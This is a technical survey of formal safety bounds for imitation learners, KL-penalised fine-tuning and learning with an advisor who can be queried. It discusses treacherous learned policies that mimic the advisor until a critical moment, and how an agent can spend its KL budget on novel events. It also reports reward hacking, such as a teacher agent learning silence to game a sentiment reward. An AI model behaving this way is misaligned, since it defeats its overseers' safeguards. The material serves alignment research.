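With w = 10⁻⁶ and α = 10⁻⁸, s is about 5 × 10³¹. Because α must shrink with w, s grows as 1/w⁴. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence a weakness and don't know whether a better rate is possible. As with the pessimistic agent, an initial period under the advisor's control can raise w, but only slowly if each rival differs from the truth on just one step.

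### The theorem on unlikely events

Let q be the probability of some bad event within T steps if the advisor acted throughout, and p the probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true policy has never left the set. Theorem 5 gives

p ≤ T²s / [ln(T²s/(27q)) − 3·ln ln(1 + (T²s/q)^(1/3)/3)]³.

The imitator's total risk is at most p + α/w.

The proof contains an equivalent condition that is easier to read:

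p ≤ q·exp((T²s/p)^(1/3)).

The exponent is the cap on queries, made larger by the p in its denominator. The p is there because Theorem 1 limits only the average number of queries over all histories, and a rare event might occur in histories where the imitator queries far more than usual. The rarer the event, the further the number of queries in those histories can exceed the average.

Setting p = 1 shows when the bound becomes empty, which is once

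s^(1/3)·T^(2/3) ≥ ln(1/q).

With the values used above, s^(1/3) is about 987. An event with a probability of one in a billion has ln(1/q) = 20.7, so the bound gives no information about it from the first step onward. The bound is informative for even a single step only if q is below about 10⁻⁴²⁸.

We have to start from an extremely small value, such as q = 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, to see how the bound depends on the horizon. The last column relies on no theorem about queries, only on the fact that θ is at most 1, so each step can at most double an event's probability.

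| Horizon T | Theorem 5 | Doubling on every step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0008% | 10⁻⁹⁹⁹⁹⁷ |
| 100 | 0.08% | 10⁻⁹⁹⁹⁷⁰ |
| 1,000 | 7.9% | 10⁻⁹⁹⁶⁹⁹ |
| 3,570 | 100% | 10⁻⁹⁸⁹²⁵ |
| 332,000 | empty | 100% |

The doubling bound is better at every horizon in the table. Theorem 5 can overtake it only when T is above about 3s, or 2.9 billion steps here, and by then the theorem applies only to events with a probability below 10^(−870 million). The theorem establishes the paper's claim that an event's probability under the imitator goes to zero as its probability under the advisor does, but it doesn't give a designer a usable number.

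Cohen and colleagues also bound the KL divergence of the imitator from the advisor. Each step adds at most θ, so the total again grows as T^(2/3). The general inequality relating divergence to event probabilities is limited by the same constants.

### Bounds that follow from the factor alone

The central inequality is more useful than Theorem 5 suggests. If the advisor would never cause an event, the imitator can't cause it either while the true policy is in the set, so the total probability that the imitator causes it is at most α/w, at any horizon.

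Now suppose the advisor can slip, but its chance of an irreparable act is at most q per step in every situation. The imitator's chance is then at most (1 + θ)q, or 2q, on each step. Over T steps,

total risk ≤ α/w + 2qT.

With q = 10⁻⁹, a million steps and α/w = 1%, the imitator's bound is 1.2%. Always deferring would carry a risk of up to 0.1%. Apart from the fixed term α/w, the imitator's bound is at most twice the advisor's. Cohen had asked Kosoy about this kind of ratio, and her H^(2/3)/β relationship doesn't provide it.

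The imitator's deviations don't compound here because earlier ones affect only which situations come up, and the assumption covers every situation. The assumption is strong, since people may act less sensibly when they take over in the middle of a task, as Kosoy conceded. The bound also doesn't cover events that build up gradually from harmless actions, such as an observer becoming convinced that a coin is biased, but Theorem 5 does.

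A designer could handle gradual events by having the imitator add up its query probabilities and defer permanently before the total exceeded a limit S. This is possible because the imitator has θ before each step. On a step where it is certain to query, every action has exactly the advisor's probability. The total risk of any event is then at most α/w + e^S·q, however long the agent runs. For S = 5 and an event that has a probability of one in a million under the advisor, the second term is 0.015%. But once the imitator deferred permanently, it would no longer be useful. Neither this bound nor the one for slips appears in the paper.

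### The effect of a lower α

A smaller α keeps the true policy in the set more reliably. It also admits more rivals, which lowers the minimum probabilities and leads to more queries. For two actions and w = 0.5:

| α | Risk that the truth leaves the set | Cap on queries in a trillion steps | Theorem 5 is empty after (q = 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% | 1% of steps | 113,000 steps |
| 0.005 | 1% | 10% of steps | 3,570 steps |
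| 0.0005 | 0.1% | 99% of steps | 113 steps |

The last column gets worse as α falls, even though lowering α is meant to make the agent safer. This is because Theorem 5 counts every query as a chance for the imitator to depart from the advisor, which is far too pessimistic when θ is close to 1. An imitator that always queries behaves exactly like its advisor, but the formula still gives it a factor of 2 per step.

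### A travel agency with fussy clients

In the paper's one small experiment, a travel agency employee recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the employee says yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3¹² (about 531,000) possible advisor policies. A client quits if the recommendations received so far fit some other set of probabilities more than 100 times better than the client's own.

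Cohen and colleagues ran the imitator with α = 10⁻¹⁴ for 32,768 steps. A client needs a recommendation on about three-eighths of these steps, or 12,300. Over 20 runs, the imitator made 487 queries on average, and no client quit.

The paper shows how the imitator chose a probability at step 1,000 of one run. The leading policy gave a certain recommendation to the second client a probability of 22%. Another policy, with odds of about one in four million, was still in the set and gave it 11%, so the imitator used 11%.

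If the policies start with equal weights, the risk that the true policy ever leaves the set is at most one in 190 million. But the cap on queries is about 6 × 10¹⁹, more than 10¹⁷ times the number observed. The factor e^487 is also too large to give a useful bound on the risk that a client quits. The imitator did much better than the theory can explain, although 20 runs without an incident are compatible with incidents in up to 14% of runs. The task also suits the method, because the true policy is on the list and no model on the list is deceptive.

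### Policies that wait for the right moment

The paper's announcement describes it as protection against a learned model with its own goals. Such a model might predict the advisor perfectly for years, gain weight, and then predict a harmful action at a critical moment so that the imitator takes it. As long as the true policy is in the set and gives that action a low probability, the imitator also gives it a low probability and queries the advisor instead.

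Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* how many queries this protection requires. Suppose there are N policies, one of them true, and N decisions. On one unknown decision, all the false policies choose the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single false policy treats the right action as catastrophic. The imitator has to query every time, so the number of queries grows as 1/w. Christiano thought w could be below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴.

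Cohen agreed that the number of queries can't be lower than this in general and that his own bound is worse. But he thought the case didn't realistically describe how learning begins. At first, at least half of the false policies would get almost any real observation wrong, so each query would remove a large share of them. Later, the number of queries needed would depend on the weight of the treacherous policies relative to the true one.

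Christiano and Cohen disagreed about that ratio. Christiano argued that if a model takes a trillion bits to describe, it wouldn't be surprising if the honest version took 100 bits more than a treacherous one, which would make the ratio 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Cohen expected the honest model to be shorter, since a treacherous model has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it. Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than one of its subroutines, for example if it first computes the subroutine and then runs it. The theorem's practical value depends on the ratio, which nobody in the discussion had a way to measure.

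Kosoy sketched an algorithm whose number of queries depends on this ratio directly. It assumes two actions, policies that never randomize, and treacherous policies with a total weight of at most M. The agent takes an action if the weight behind it leads by more than M, or if no surviving policy favours the other action. Otherwise it queries. Each query removes about half of the remaining weight until that weight is close to M, and after that at least one policy. The total is of order

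log(1/M) + M/w.

With M = 10⁻³ and w = 10⁻⁶, this is about 1,000 queries, compared with about a million if the count grew as 1/w. Christiano accepted that the sketch settled the question for policies that never randomize. For policies that do, he expected the number of queries to grow as (M/w)², because a treacherous policy could act through many small shifts in its probabilities.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. They respond to six arguments to the contrary, including one from Christiano about treacherous models of this kind. Their argument is informal and doesn't improve the constants in the 2022 theorems.

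### When the advisor's policy is not on the list

Every result in the 2022 paper assumes realizability. Cohen argued in the announcement that this assumption is less demanding for an imitator than for an agent that models the world, because an imitator can be a larger program than the advisor it models, while a world-model has to describe a world that contains the agent itself. According to the paper, however, there will always be some mismatch between a real advisor and any computational model of it.

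The proof does not protect against such a mismatch. Suppose an advisor takes a fatal action once in a million steps in some situation, but every policy in the top set gives that action a probability of 5%, and the policies agree on everything else. The imitator then takes the action 5% of the time. Because the policies don't disagree, θ is zero, so the imitator never queries the advisor and never detects their shared error.

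Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that if the best approximation on the list rarely causes a bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it too, but they leave this to later research. Kosoy hoped that infra-Bayesianism, her theory of learning with hypotheses that describe the world only partly, could handle the general case. Christiano was unsure whether it would.

Setting α too high has the same effect as a missing policy. Koen Holtman, another commenter, imagined 10¹⁰ equally weighted policies that behave identically until all but the true one attack the operator. With α = 10⁻⁴, the top set holds only 10,000 policies and almost certainly excludes the true one. The imitator then attacks without querying. Theorem 2 gives no assurance here, since α/w is a million. With α below 10⁻¹⁰, the set holds all the policies and the imitator queries in time.

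Holtman added that if the operator dies, later queries return no action. The imitator then eventually learns to do nothing, which matches its advisor perfectly. Convergence to the advisor's policy is therefore not evidence of safety unless the imitator was also safe while learning.

More recent work relaxes related assumptions in settings where the learner can practise or stop. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) studies learners that can't match the expert with any policy available to them. Such a learner may copy the next move correctly and still fail. A simulated humanoid might know how to finish a backflip from the halfway point but never get there, and a robot without a sense of touch might bring a peg close to a hole and then fail to insert it. Both problems apply to any imitator that trades control with a more skilled advisor. The learners in that paper improve by practising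 from chosen starting states, which isn't possible where mistakes are permanent.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) deals with an environment that behaves differently from the one in which the expert gave its demonstrations. The learner may abstain, and the measure of regret accounts for this. The learner uses fixed data from both environments, without interacting with the new one during learning. The guarantees hold with high probability even if the environment's behaviour has changed arbitrarily. The learner stops where the 2022 imitator would query, so it requires that stopping be safe.

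### Running thousands of policies at once

If the list contains only programs that run in linear time, a computer can in principle carry out the imitator's algorithm. However, this could require a lot of computation, because the top set can hold up to 1/α policies and the imitator has to consult all of them on every step. At the setting used for the travel agency, the top set could hold up to 10¹⁴ policies if the list were long enough.

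Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment" for the problem of learned models with the wrong goals, first objected that the paper assumes this problem away by positing a perfect Bayesian learner. He withdrew the objection after Rohin Shah pointed out that the Bayesian updating represents the training process, which could still select a treacherous policy. But Hubinger still doubted that anyone would train a system this way. Ordinary training searches locally and returns one model that is easy to find, and he expected this to be more efficient, for any given amount of computing power, than tracking a large population of models.

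Christiano made a similar point about running the system. Efficient algorithms will probably evaluate one hypothesis most of the time, so consulting many could multiply the computation by M/w. Kosoy proposed approximating the top set with several networks trained from different random starting points. Vlad Mikulik, another commenter, worried that such networks could all make the same mistake, and Hubinger cited evidence that larger networks trained in the same way become more alike. In that case, the networks would make the same wrong prediction and the imitator wouldn't query, just as when the true hypothesis is missing from the list. Cohen accepted this and said he claimed a solution only for idealized Bayesian reasoning.

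### No better than the advisor

Kosoy's agent with a sane advisor relies on the advisor to take an optimal action occasionally. The imitator doesn't, because it doesn't need to know which actions are good. If the advisor never takes the best action, the imitator won't either, which is not an error under any of the theorems. Cohen pointed out that the imitator's designers also don't need to estimate how likely the advisor is to enter each possible trap. They need only a lower bound on w to choose α.

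The tradeoff is that the imitator's choices are no better than its advisor's. In the coin-flip example, a perfect imitator earns the advisor's average of 3/4 forever, even after thousands of flips have made it obvious that heads pays more. The imitator can still save the advisor's time, and because it is a program, it may run faster and at lower cost.

One proposal is to repeat the process, using a person assisted by several copies of each imitator as the advisor for the next. Cohen thought the bounds would carry over from one round to the next but grow each time. Kosoy compared this to running a single imitator for longer, which would require a smaller α. The assisted person would also be harder to model, so realizability would become less plausible with every round.

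The other option is to bring reward back and limit how far the agent may depart from the imitator in pursuit of it. Cohen and colleagues suggest this in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, which penalizes the agent's KL divergence from the imitator's lowest plausible probabilities. As long as the advisor's true policy is in the top set, these probabilities are never higher than the advisor's, so the penalty is at least as large as it would be with the advisor's true policy as the reference. An ordinary Bayesian average doesn't guarantee this, because it can leave some probability on actions that the advisor would never take.

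## Limiting how far a trained policy departs from a trusted one

Developers of language models often train a system for reward while limiting how far it departs from a fixed earlier policy, called the base policy. The base policy is then the advisor. The agent never hands control to it, so there are no queries to count. The only protection is a penalty or cap on the agent's KL divergence from the base policy.

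### The penalty and its optimum

A language model writes text in pieces called tokens, each usually a short word or part of one. It first learns to predict text that people wrote, and developers then fine-tune a copy by reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual objective as

expected reward − λ · (KL divergence of the agent from the base policy),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The reward typically comes from a learned model, and an agent that maximised it without a penalty could exploit that model's errors.

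Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models were trained this way. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the penalty as part of the dominant algorithm for improving reasoning, but adds that some recent work drops it as too conservative for long chains of reasoning.

Penalising divergence from the base policy also limits how far the agent can diverge. The agent could avoid the penalty by copying the base policy, so a fully optimised agent never incurs a penalty larger than the reward it gains by diverging. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its divergence is at most 1/λ, or 10 nats for λ = 0.1.

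The exact optimum is safer than this figure suggests. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows that the optimal policy multiplies the base policy's probability for each response by e^(reward/λ) and then rescales. With λ = 0.1 and the same range of rewards, no response can become more than about 22,000 times as likely, so an event with a base probability of 10⁻⁹ stays below 0.003%. But a trained network only approximates the optimum, so this bound may not hold for it, whereas the KL inequality holds for every policy whose divergence is within the budget.

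### From a budget to a probability

If an event has a base probability of 10⁻⁹, the inequality that Gerchinovitz and colleagues proved limits its probability under the agent to about 8% with a total budget of 1 nat and about 52% with 10 nats. Solving the two-coin version numerically lowers the first limit to 5.9% and leaves the second at about 52%. With a budget of ln(10⁹), or about 20.7 nats, the agent can make the event certain.

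Most policies within the budget would stay far from these limits. But if the event depends only on the agent's own actions, some policy reaches the numerical limit exactly, so no bound based on the KL divergence alone can be tighter.

A fixed budget per step adds up. With 0.001 nats per step, the limits for the same event are:

| Steps | Total budget in nats | Largest possible probability |
|---|---|---|
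| 100 | 0.1 | 0.68% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5.9% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 52% |
| 20,700 | 20.7 | 100% |

To keep the probability of an unsafe action below 1% over 10,000 steps, the designers would have to limit the total KL divergence from the base policy to about 0.15 nats, or 0.000015 nats per step. If they limit only the average per step, the agent can copy the base policy for thousands of steps and use all the permitted divergence at one moment.

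Papers on fine-tuning often use Pinsker's inequality instead, which bounds how much an event's probability can rise, regardless of how rare the event was. *Shape it Up!* (2025) bounds the increase in the probability of a harmful response by √(2K), for a divergence of K nats. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses the tighter form √(K/2). For K = 0.1, the tighter form allows an increase of 22 percentage points, compared with a limit of 0.68% in the table. The second paper also notes that the bound holds only for the prompts and context in which K was measured. Its training penalty applies with a safety guardrail in place, so it provides no bound for plain chat.

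The inequality limits good outcomes in the same way. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies it to correct answers to math problems. If the base policy solves a problem with probability 10⁻⁹, an agent with a budget of 1 nat solves it at most 5.9% of the time.

### When the base policy is a prediction of a person

All these figures depend on the base policy's probability for the event. A learned copy of a trusted person may give the event a much higher probability than the person does. Cohen and colleagues prove that this gap persists even for an ideal predictor, no matter how much data it has.

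The predictor is Bayesian. It assigns prior weight to every policy that a computer could in a certain sense approximate, halving the weight for each extra bit in the policy's program. It learns from a trusted person's past actions, and its predictions of the person's next action are the base policy. The agent's goal is a utility function U, such as the sum of its rewards.

Suppose an event E happens for the first time. Theorem 1 says that, for any target value v below the best achievable, some policy exceeds v and has a total KL divergence from the base policy, over the rest of its life, of less than Δ·ln 2 nats, where

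Δ = d + ℓ(U) + ℓ(E) + ℓ(v·ξ).

Here ℓ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U, recognises E or produces the number v·ξ, and d is a constant. The number ξ is the probability that the predictor gave to the history so far. It may take many bits to write down, but a small adjustment to v can turn the product into a rounder number. (The published statement divides by log 2 where the proof supports multiplying by it. With natural logarithms, the printed bound is true but looser.)

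The proof resembles the one for Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, but here the construction works against safety:

1. For every policy on the predictor's list, the list also contains a variant that behaves identically until E happens and then pursues U.
2. The variant's program is at most Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
3. Until E happens, the two make the same predictions, so no data can change this ratio.
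4. When E happens, variants that pursue U therefore hold at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the posterior.
5. The base policy thus gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it, which limits the divergence to Δ·ln 2.

The agent incurs this penalty only once, because the predictor soon assigns the new behaviour a high probability. Suppose the variants hold a share of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and all other hypotheses give each of the agent's strange actions a probability of 1%. The first five strange actions add 4.6, 4.6, 3.9, 0.7 and 0.01 nats. Further ones add almost nothing, and the total never exceeds 13.9 nats. If the agent were instead compared with a person who really took each such action 1% of the time, the penalty would stay at 4.6 nats per action and reach 4,600 nats after 1,000 actions.

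### Novel situations and simple behaviours

The theorem requires an event E that has never happened before. If E had already happened and the person had carried on normally, the variants would have made wrong predictions and lost their weight. More training data rules out more events, but new ones keep occurring. The agent can copy the base policy without penalty until one occurs.

Cohen and colleagues show that the description length of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, after a trillion steps, the agent can wait for step 2⁴⁰, which takes only a few bits to describe beyond a fixed overhead. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

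The predictor gives more weight to shorter programs. "Search for the actions with the highest reward" is far shorter than a description of a person's habits, even if carrying it out takes an astronomical amount of computation. The predictor therefore needs especially strong evidence to rule out reward-maximising behaviour. The designers fear this behaviour most because they believe that near-maximal reward requires something harmful, such as seizing control of the reward signal. That belief is the motivation for the theorem, which doesn't prove it.

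How much this should worry a developer depends on the size of Δ. Cohen and colleagues describe d as the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements, and call it small. If all the pieces took 300 characters of code, or 2,400 bits, the bound would be about 1,700 nats. The theorem would then not show that a lifetime budget of 10 or 20 nats is unsafe, but it would be a serious problem for a per-token budget. At 10 nats per 256 tokens, an agent would accumulate 1,700 nats after about 43,000 tokens.

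No real predictor considers every program, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that the ideal predictor represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure suggests that systems closer to it may fail too. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable policy exists, and a particular training method might never find it.

Capping total variation distance instead of KL divergence may make things worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. Under a cap of 1%, an agent could take an action with probability 1% even if the trusted person would never take it. Any finite cap on KL divergence would rule this out, because the agent's divergence from that person would be infinite. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent under a total variation cap raises the probability only of actions that maximise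 its utility, even when the base policy is the trusted person's own.

### A teacher that learns to say nothing

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model from 2023. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. A separate model judged how positive the sentiment of each reply was, and the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on that judgment. The unmodified Mixtral also served as the base policy.

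Each conversation ended at 256 tokens. A constant penalty per token was hard to tune because the agent either ignored it once it had found a rewarding strategy or never learned anything. The researchers therefore built a hard cap of 10 or 20 nats per conversation into the network. They trained three agents with the 20-nat cap and four with the 10-nat cap, then discarded one of the four because it had learned to earn much less reward than the others.

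With a KL limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which scores 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few responses, and staying silent after that added very little, as in the proof. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent couldn't change the spacing and stayed silent only some of the time, although it used nearly all 10 nats trying to do so.

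GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of transcripts. The figures give the share of comparisons that each side won, with margins of error of up to 5.1 percentage points:

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base policy | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10 nats against base policy | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

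The researchers then doubled the length of the conversation without raising the total budget, which halved the budget per token. Empty responses remained about as frequent with a total budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. A low divergence per token is therefore not evidence that the agent behaves like the base policy.

A KL divergence of ten nats from the base policy is enough for an agent to always do something that the base policy does in one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations behind the training data has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so they guess that the agent is further from the people who wrote the data than from Mixtral. This step matters most for the theory, but they didn't measure it, and scraped text might contain more empty turns than one would expect. The experiment also doesn't show that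 reward-seeking policies are simple in general, because the simplicity of silence has nothing to do with its high reward.

### Later evidence on KL penalties

Cohen and colleagues' paper appeared at a conference in July 2025, according to its proceedings page. Later experiments have mostly tested whether a KL penalty prevents reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted.

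*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, on rewards from a weak judge, using penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. According to a stronger judge, all the policies hacked the reward in similar ways.

In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a KL penalty helped a great deal with an ordinary reward model, but the policy did better without the penalty when the reward model was trained to give cautious scores. The value of a penalty thus depends on the errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* makes this precise for the case where the base policy is acceptable. If extremely large errors are common enough (a heavy-tailed distribution), some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward at a small KL divergence from the base policy while being no more useful than it. The reward models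 tested in that paper seemed to have light-tailed errors, for which the problem doesn't arise.

A penalty can also hold back good behaviour. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), raising the penalty's weight to 0.3 cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it tied the model to the base policy's mix of right and wrong answers. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a strong penalty keeps the agent close to a mediocre base policy, while a weak one lets it exploit the reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that no such penalty can guarantee fewer wrong answers that pass an automatic check without also losing correct ones, because the penalty does not distinguish between right and wrong answers that pass.

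None of these experiments compares a base policy with the people it imitates, so they neither confirm nor refute Cohen and colleagues' explanation.

### A stricter base policy

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to measure divergence from the querying imitator's lowest plausible probabilities. They describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". As long as the person's true policy is among the plausible models, any policy within the divergence budget by this measure is also within the same budget of the person's true policy.

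This corrects the base policy, but the size of the budget still matters. If the person would cause an event with probability 10⁻⁹, a budget of 10 nats allows the agent to cause it with probability up to 52%.

Disagreement between the plausible models also uses up the divergence budget. If the lowest probabilities they give each action sum to 90%, even the closest policy that always acts diverges by 0.105 nats on that step, and a budget of 10 nats lasts about 95 such steps. The agent therefore has to be able to decline to act, and ideally asks the person instead.

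Cohen and colleagues couldn't test the remedy because nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of it. They suggest an ensemble of models as a possible step, but are reluctant to endorse using one where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all relevant hypotheses.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a related method that can run on existing models. The method draws a response from one of k models at random. It averages the s lowest probabilities that the models give to this response, divides the result by the average of all k probabilities, and accepts the response with the resulting probability. After a set number of rejections, it abstains. With five models and s = 3, it never accepts a response that only one or two of them would produce, but it can still accept a mistake that all five share.

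A reader of Cohen and colleagues' forum post objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI system to do what people can't. The reader might gladly reward a system for curing malaria even if it took steps no person would take. Another commenter replied that anyone who can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. In the paper, Cohen and colleagues concede part of the objection. They expect the remedy to allow "decently-superhuman performance" but offer no way to reach the best possible performance.

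## Avoiding catastrophe without Bayesian inference: an impossibility and an algorithm

The pessimistic agent and the imitator both maintain a posterior over a list of hypotheses, and a list long enough to include the truth is usually too long to compute with. Plaut and colleagues (2024) replace the posterior with a measure of distance between situations. Their agent asks for help when its situation is too unlike those in which it has seen the advisor act.

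### The product of payoffs

On each of T steps, the agent receives an input x, a list of n numbers describing its situation. It either picks an action or queries the advisor, which shows the action π(x) it would take. The payoff sₜ(x, a) is the probability that action a causes no catastrophe on step t, given that none has happened before. The product of all T payoffs is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe on all T steps.

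The agent never observes a payoff. People can see whether a catastrophe happened, but rarely how likely it was. The agent therefore learns about safety only from its queries, whereas in standard online learning it finds out the right action after every step.

Regret is the logarithm of the advisor's product minus the logarithm of the agent's. Equivalently,

agent's chance of survival = advisor's chance of survival × e^(−regret).

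A regret of 0.01 lowers the chance of survival by about 1% of its value, and a regret of 1 lowers it by 63%. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret to go to zero as T grows.

Regret here is the difference between the logarithms of the advisor's and the agent's chances of survival, because the plain difference would be too forgiving when the advisor itself is likely to fail. If the advisor has a risk of 10⁻⁴ per step and the agent's risk is ten times higher, their chances of surviving a million steps are about e^(−100) and e^(−1000). The plain difference is practically zero, while the logarithmic regret is about 900.

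The logarithm also requires that the advisor's payoff never fall below some positive number m. Plaut and colleagues argue that m should be close to 1 when the stakes are high, and that people should perhaps not use AI at all for a task without such an advisor.

Both products use the inputs the agent actually encountered. If the agent drives onto a frozen lake where even the advisor would have only a 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe, both products halve and the regret stays the same. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, by Plaut and colleagues, extends the approach to environments where actions change later states.

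### Local generalization

The agent needs some reason to believe that what it saw the advisor do in one situation is informative about another. Plaut and colleagues assume that there is a constant L such that, for any two inputs x and x′ and every step t,

|sₜ(x, π(x)) − sₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′).

The first payoff comes from taking the advisor's action for the current input, and the second from taking its action for a similar input. The second payoff is lower by at most L times the distance between the two inputs. In the paper's example, if a doctor can safely ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location is probably safe to ignore too.

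The local generalization assumption concerns both the environment and the advisor. If the safety of each action changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, and the advisor always picks the safest action, then the assumption holds with constant 2L. The factor of 2 arises because the proof compares x with x′ and then x′ with x, and safety can change by up to L times the distance in each comparison. An erratic advisor can violate the assumption even in a smooth environment, by choosing a dangerous action for one input and a safe one for a nearby input.

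### Why a few queries are not enough

Local generalization alone doesn't make the problem solvable. Theorem 4.1 states that if an agent's queries grow more slowly than T, its worst-case regret grows without limit, at least in proportion to

L·√(T/(Q+1)),

where Q is the largest expected number of queries in any environment. A corollary covers an advisor that never causes a catastrophe. The agent's worst-case chance of survival still goes to zero, so the plain difference between the two chances tends to 1. (The printed corollary takes a supremum over environments, but the proof is about the least favourable one.)

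The proof uses inputs that fall uniformly between 0 and 1, and divides this interval into f equal sections. There are two actions, and in each section one of them is perfectly safe. The other is equally safe at the edges of the section, but its risk rises towards the middle as fast as local generalization permits, reaching L/(2f). A coin flip for each section decides which action is the safe one, and only the advisor knows the results.

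Because both actions are safe at the edges, the coin flips can be independent without violating local generalization. The agent therefore learns nothing about one section by querying in another. In a section where it has never queried, it can only guess, and it guesses wrong half the time.

With a million steps, L = 1, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, the agent knows the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. About 900,000 inputs fall in the other sections, and the agent picks the wrong action for about 450,000 of them. A wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the regret is about 450,000/40,000 = 11.25. The agent's chance of survival is about e^(−11.25), or one in 77,000, while the advisor would certainly have survived.

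The number of sections matters a great deal. Here is the same estimate, still with 1,000 queries, for different values of f:

| Sections | Risk of an average wrong action | Regret | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 31 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 10,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 11 | 0.0013% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 400,000 | 1.2 | 29% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 4,000,000 | 0.12 | 88% |

With only 1,000 sections, the agent could query once in each and add almost no risk. With as many sections as steps, wrong actions do so little harm that regret never exceeds about L/8, however long the run. The proof therefore sets f to about √(Q·T), which grows faster than the number of queries but more slowly than T.

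These figures come from the informal argument. The full proof must allow for chance variation in the inputs and the coin flips, and its bound is weaker by a factor of 16. With 10,000 sections, it shows only that the regret is at least 0.70, so the chance of survival is at most about 50%.

Many more queries would not make the agent safe. Even with 100,000 queries, or one for every ten steps, the agent has an estimated regret of 0.31 and a 27% chance of catastrophe in an environment with 200,000 sections.

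### Policies that an agent can learn

In this construction, the advisor's action in one section gives no information about its action in the next. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the advisor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. They use two standard measures of simplicity, both defined here for the case of two actions.

The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of actions. Threshold policies, for example, take one action below some cutoff and the other above it. A threshold policy can take either action on a single input, but given two inputs, it can't take the "above" action on the lower one and the "below" action on the higher one, so the VC dimension is 1. The class of all coin-flip policies in the impossibility proof has a VC dimension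 of f.

The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner by choosing inputs one at a time. It is infinite for thresholds. The adversary presents the midpoint of the range in which the cutoff could still lie, then declares whichever answer the learner didn't give correct. This halves the range, and the adversary can repeat it indefinitely.

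The adversary in this example has to place inputs precisely in ever smaller intervals. Smoothed inputs prevent this because the adversary chooses only a probability distribution on each step, and no region may receive more than 1/σ times the probability it would have under uniform inputs. With σ = 0.01, for instance, the adversary can confine each input to 1% of the space, but not to a smaller region.

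Standard online learning is possible if the class has finite Littlestone dimension, or if it has finite VC dimension and the inputs are smoothed. Plaut and colleagues show that the same conditions are enough to avoid catastrophe, given an advisor and local generalization. In both cases, the adversary may choose each input based on everything the agent has done so far.

### The algorithm

The agent first replaces its class of policies with a finite list that approximates it. It gives every policy on the list the same weight. The designer chooses a number ε, and on each step the agent does the following:

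1. With probability 1/√(εT), it queries the advisor at random. It then lowers the weight of every policy on the list that would have acted differently.
2. If it did not query, it draws a policy at random according to the weights and looks up the action that this policy proposes.
3. It searches its memory for the nearest earlier input on which it saw the advisor take that same action. If the distance is greater than ε^(1/n), it queries the advisor and stores the input and the advisor's action.
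4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

Steps 1 and 2 are a version of Hedge, a standard method for learning from the advice of many experts. Ordinary Hedge updates its weights on every time step, but this agent gets feedback only when it queries. Plaut and colleagues rely on Russo and others' analysis of the modified version.

With T = 10⁶, ε = 10⁻⁴ and a VC dimension of 1, the agent makes a random query on 10% of steps, and each disagreement reduces a policy's weight by about 0.7%. The updates are small because the agent needs to perform well on any sequence of inputs, including a misleading one.

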